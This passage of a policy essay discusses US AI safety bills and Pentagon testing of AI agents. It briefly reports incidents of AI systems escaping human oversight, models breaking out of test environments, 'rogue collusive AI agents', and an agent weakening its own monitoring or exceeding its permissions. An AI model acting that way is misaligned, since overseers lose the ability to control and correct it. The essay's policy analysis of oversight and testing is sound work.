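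Khlaaf and West also complain that organizations focused on AI safety have too much influence on policy. Danzig's work is a small test of this complaint, because Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a good deal of AI safety research, recommended a $260,000 grant to CNAS to support his outreach on technological risks. That included publishing a manuscript he had already drafted, which apparently became *Technology Roulette*. Readers should know about the money, but the report called for more attention to accidents and safer designs, which is close to what Khlaaf and West want.

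Their description of escape from control as speculative has become harder to defend since April 2025. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups cited incidents from that summer in which AI systems had escaped human oversight. These incidents don't show that AI threatens human existence, but researchers can now study the smaller danger of AI escaping oversight by using records of what the systems did.

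Khlaaf and West's definition of safety could also cover it. They say that safety engineering must prevent a system from affecting its surroundings in hazardous ways, "including due to the system intent itself". An agent that weakens its own monitoring would seem to pose such a hazard. Testers could meet their standard by specifying the agent, its job and its permissions, then setting a limit on how often it may exceed those permissions. Khlaaf and West are right that the company selling the agent shouldn't choose that limit.

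### Who would own the problem under the new bills?

Members of Congress had put forward three major bills on advanced AI by December 4, 2026, and all of them would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test the models? | Main federal control |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
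| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Companies would need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models |

The sponsors of two of the bills are clearly worried about AI escaping control. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, complained of models that "break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, had warned in September about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

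The SAFE AI Act would deal with the problem most directly. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight and to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy.

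Commerce is a sensible choice to handle problems that begin in training. Its staff could examine a model before its developer used or sold it to anyone, including the Pentagon, and one good examination could serve every agency. But an examiner at the developer couldn't see how an agent would behave once the Army connected it to supply databases and gave it new permissions. The Pentagon would have to test that itself, whichever bill passed.

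The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to stop a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if the act became law in January 2027. The Pentagon's own steering committee on advanced AI is due to expire at the end of 2027, so there could be half a year with neither the committee nor most of the act's measures in place.

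Danzig doubts that Congress can direct changes of this sort by itself. He told ChinaTalk that Congress is better at slowing down or speeding up change than at directing it, because it can't give a large organization the constant attention that reform requires. A law could require the Pentagon to test its AI agents, but the department's civilian leaders would have to find the testers and protect them from pressure to hurry.

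A fourth bill, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). If the bill applied to the military's copies, it would probably conflict with Trump's rule against vendor interference. One solution would be to give the Pentagon the switch for those copies, but it would then need people who could recognize when to use it.
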